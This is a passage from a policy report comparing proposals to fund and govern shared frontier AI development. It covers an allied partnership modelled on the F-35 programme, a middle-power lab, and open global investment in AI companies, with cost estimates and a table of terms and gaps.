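Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, modelled a third plan on the F-35 fighter programme. He describes it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in September 2024 and published in July 2025. The United States, its allies and leading AI companies would share the costs, and the data centres would be in the United States. Belfield expects that the American government would consult the others but make the final decisions.

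The partners would start with a pilot project. Since companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, the partnership would promise to buy the next generation. It would train a model and then decide, every year or two, whether to pay for a larger data centre. Deciding in stages is one of the plan's main strengths, because members would never have to risk the whole sum at once.

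If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers could join or make do with older chips and smaller models. Belfield recognises that this would concentrate power and could stifle innovation. It would also be extremely expensive, because the partnership would have to replace much of the demand from companies that are spending nearly $700 billion this year.

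Members could use the models through a central service. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the models and sell access to them. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection.

Belfield's cost estimates have held up fairly well, though their ranges are very wide. He expected a one-gigawatt data centre to cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and the actual price is about $35 billion to $50 billion. For the next generation, he expected three to eight gigawatts and a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At today's prices, that much capacity would cost $105 billion to $400 billion.

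The F-35 programme is a good precedent for American control but a weak one for sharing costs. Belfield puts its initial research and development at $400 billion, but that is closer to the cost of developing the aircraft and buying the whole American fleet. The eight partners promised roughly $4.5 billion towards development, which would cover less than 8% of the five-member lab's costs for one year.

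Since allies would have no formal vote, their main protection would be the freedom to withdraw. That protection would weaken once they had paid for data centres in the United States. Turkey, for example, paid for F-35s but has received neither the jets nor a refund. The American export controls of June 2026 give allies another reason to demand guaranteed access before they contribute.

Belfield compares the partnership with purely private and purely American projects on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. He argues that rising costs could still make the United States want partners. The allies could also threaten to build their own lab, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology. He regards this as a poor second choice because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

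### A lab for middle powers

The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025, proposes a lab for countries with strong AI research that can't afford to stay at the frontier alone. The United States and China would be left out. Members would contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and those that contributed more would get more access to the models. The lab would have a few core sites, rather than one in every member country, so that enough researchers could work in the same place.

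The plan has no total budget or scale of contributions, but it projects the costs of the leading training run and the largest computing cluster. The training run figures include hardware and electricity but not staff, and the cluster figures cover only chips, servers and networking.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
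| Leading cluster | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The cluster projections already look too low. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networking for one gigawatt cost $24 billion, more than the blueprint projected for a cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues urge caution with their figures and mention much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A leading lab may pay for several runs and clusters in a year, so a government that took $1.1 billion or $5.7 billion as its yearly cost would greatly underestimate it.

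The blueprint relied on Europe having five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which is more computing power than governments have funded. The EU's tender requires only three sites to have that many chips, and only after they expand. Brookings expects the first gigafactories to open around mid-2028. Members would also start with little computing power. Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. The largest single data centre had about ten times that much computing power in May 2026.

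Brookings agrees that middle powers should work together but doubts that they should build another general-purpose model. Chinese developers offer models close to the frontier very cheaply, so Brookings would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where governments care who controls the system. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. It acknowledges that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions, and suggests that governments use their purchasing budgets to guarantee demand. EU public bodies alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year.

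Abecassis and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in the blueprint, arguing that countries which rely on others' models lose the income that pays for the next generation of models, while their whole economies work with weaker tools. They also believe that members could reach the frontier by developing better methods, without matching American spending. If the attempt failed, members would still have trained researchers, good data and computing centres. This is a reasonable case for a modest investment, but it is less convincing for a $60 billion lab, since the lab's chips would soon lose most of their value.

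The United States might also object. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that the EU, Japan and South Korea have signed. In the draft, the department tells countries they can't combine the agreement with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter. A middle-power lab would be vulnerable to such pressure because, as Abecassis and colleagues concede, it would still need American chips.

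### Buying shares in AI companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving frontier AI development to private companies instead of creating a new lab. Governments, funds and ordinary people around the world could buy shares in these companies. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign investors to sell. Bostrom considers today's system a rough version of this plan, so the plan could start much sooner than a treaty organisation.

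In one version, a single American company has three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI could buy the second and third classes, and the third might go to selected founders. Profits and control could then go to very different people. If 98% of the shares had one vote and 2% had 1,000, the owners of the 2% would hold 95% of the votes. Bostrom uses these vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely.

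Bostrom argues that this would be less unequal than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. World share ownership probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The five-member joint lab would score about 0.87 if it divided its profits by investment and each country shared them equally among its people.

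The plan needs no public budget, since investors already finance the companies, but governments that want a meaningful stake would have to spend heavily. Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in February 2026. At that price, C's yearly dues of $5 billion would have bought 1.4% of the company, and E's $1 billion 0.3%. Neither stake would guarantee access to a model. When Anthropic switched off its newest models in June, its foreign shareholders lost access along with everyone else.

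Critics doubt that governments would keep their promise not to seize such valuable companies. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the plan is to work, not whether it is desirable, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. Others object that the plan does little about misuse or AI systems that escape control, and would not lead to a pause in development. Bostrom answers that governments could add further rules, but agrees that a pause would need a different plan.

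The cryptographer Wei Dai argues that open investment rewards the people who run and fund AI companies for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it could be wrong to punish investors afterwards for following existing incentives, and would rely on moral criticism instead. He accepts that higher taxes would fit the plan, as long as they did not approach 100%. He is not strongly convinced that his plan is the right one, and offers it mainly for comparison with the others.

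### Terms and gaps

| | Intelsat for AGI | European lab | Allied partnership | Middle-power lab | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Founders, then other investors | EU, governments, companies | United States, allies, companies | Member governments | Private and public investors |
| How they divide the bill | By equity | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Each investor chooses |
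| Form of payment | Equity, goods and services | Cash, infrastructure, programme funding | Cash, chips, staff, energy | Cash, computing time, data, staff | Shares |
| Value of payments in kind | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Does not apply |
| Who gets access | Customers in member countries and those in good standing | Everyone at first, then licensed firms | Users or licensed bodies in member countries | Members, according to contribution | Customers, subject to national rules |
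| Who owns the models | The organisation | Not fully specified, companies may get part | Not specified | Members decide | The companies |
| If a member pays late | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No dues to pay |
| If a member leaves | Not specified | Expulsion possible, no terms for refunds | Free to leave, no terms for refunds | Not specified | Sells its shares |

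The Brookings proposal comes closest to setting a rule for late payment. Members of its middle-power project would keep their access to computing power and models only as long as they kept contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could dominate or hold out for better terms.

That rule would fit the European and middle-power labs reasonably well, because neither has a member that obviously controls everything. It would be much weaker in the two American-led plans, where the United States would host at least half of the computing power and could make or block any decision to suspend its own access. Its partners would need protection that doesn't depend on a vote, such as dues paid in advance and held outside the United States.

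Governments could fill several of the other gaps with existing rules. They could value each chip when it starts working, as described earlier, and pay departing members the book value of their share. It is harder to find an existing rule for dividing the bill, because the division depends on who joins and what each member could do alone. Of the four, only Forethought gives percentages, and it doesn't specify how the 15% would be divided among the eight smaller founders.
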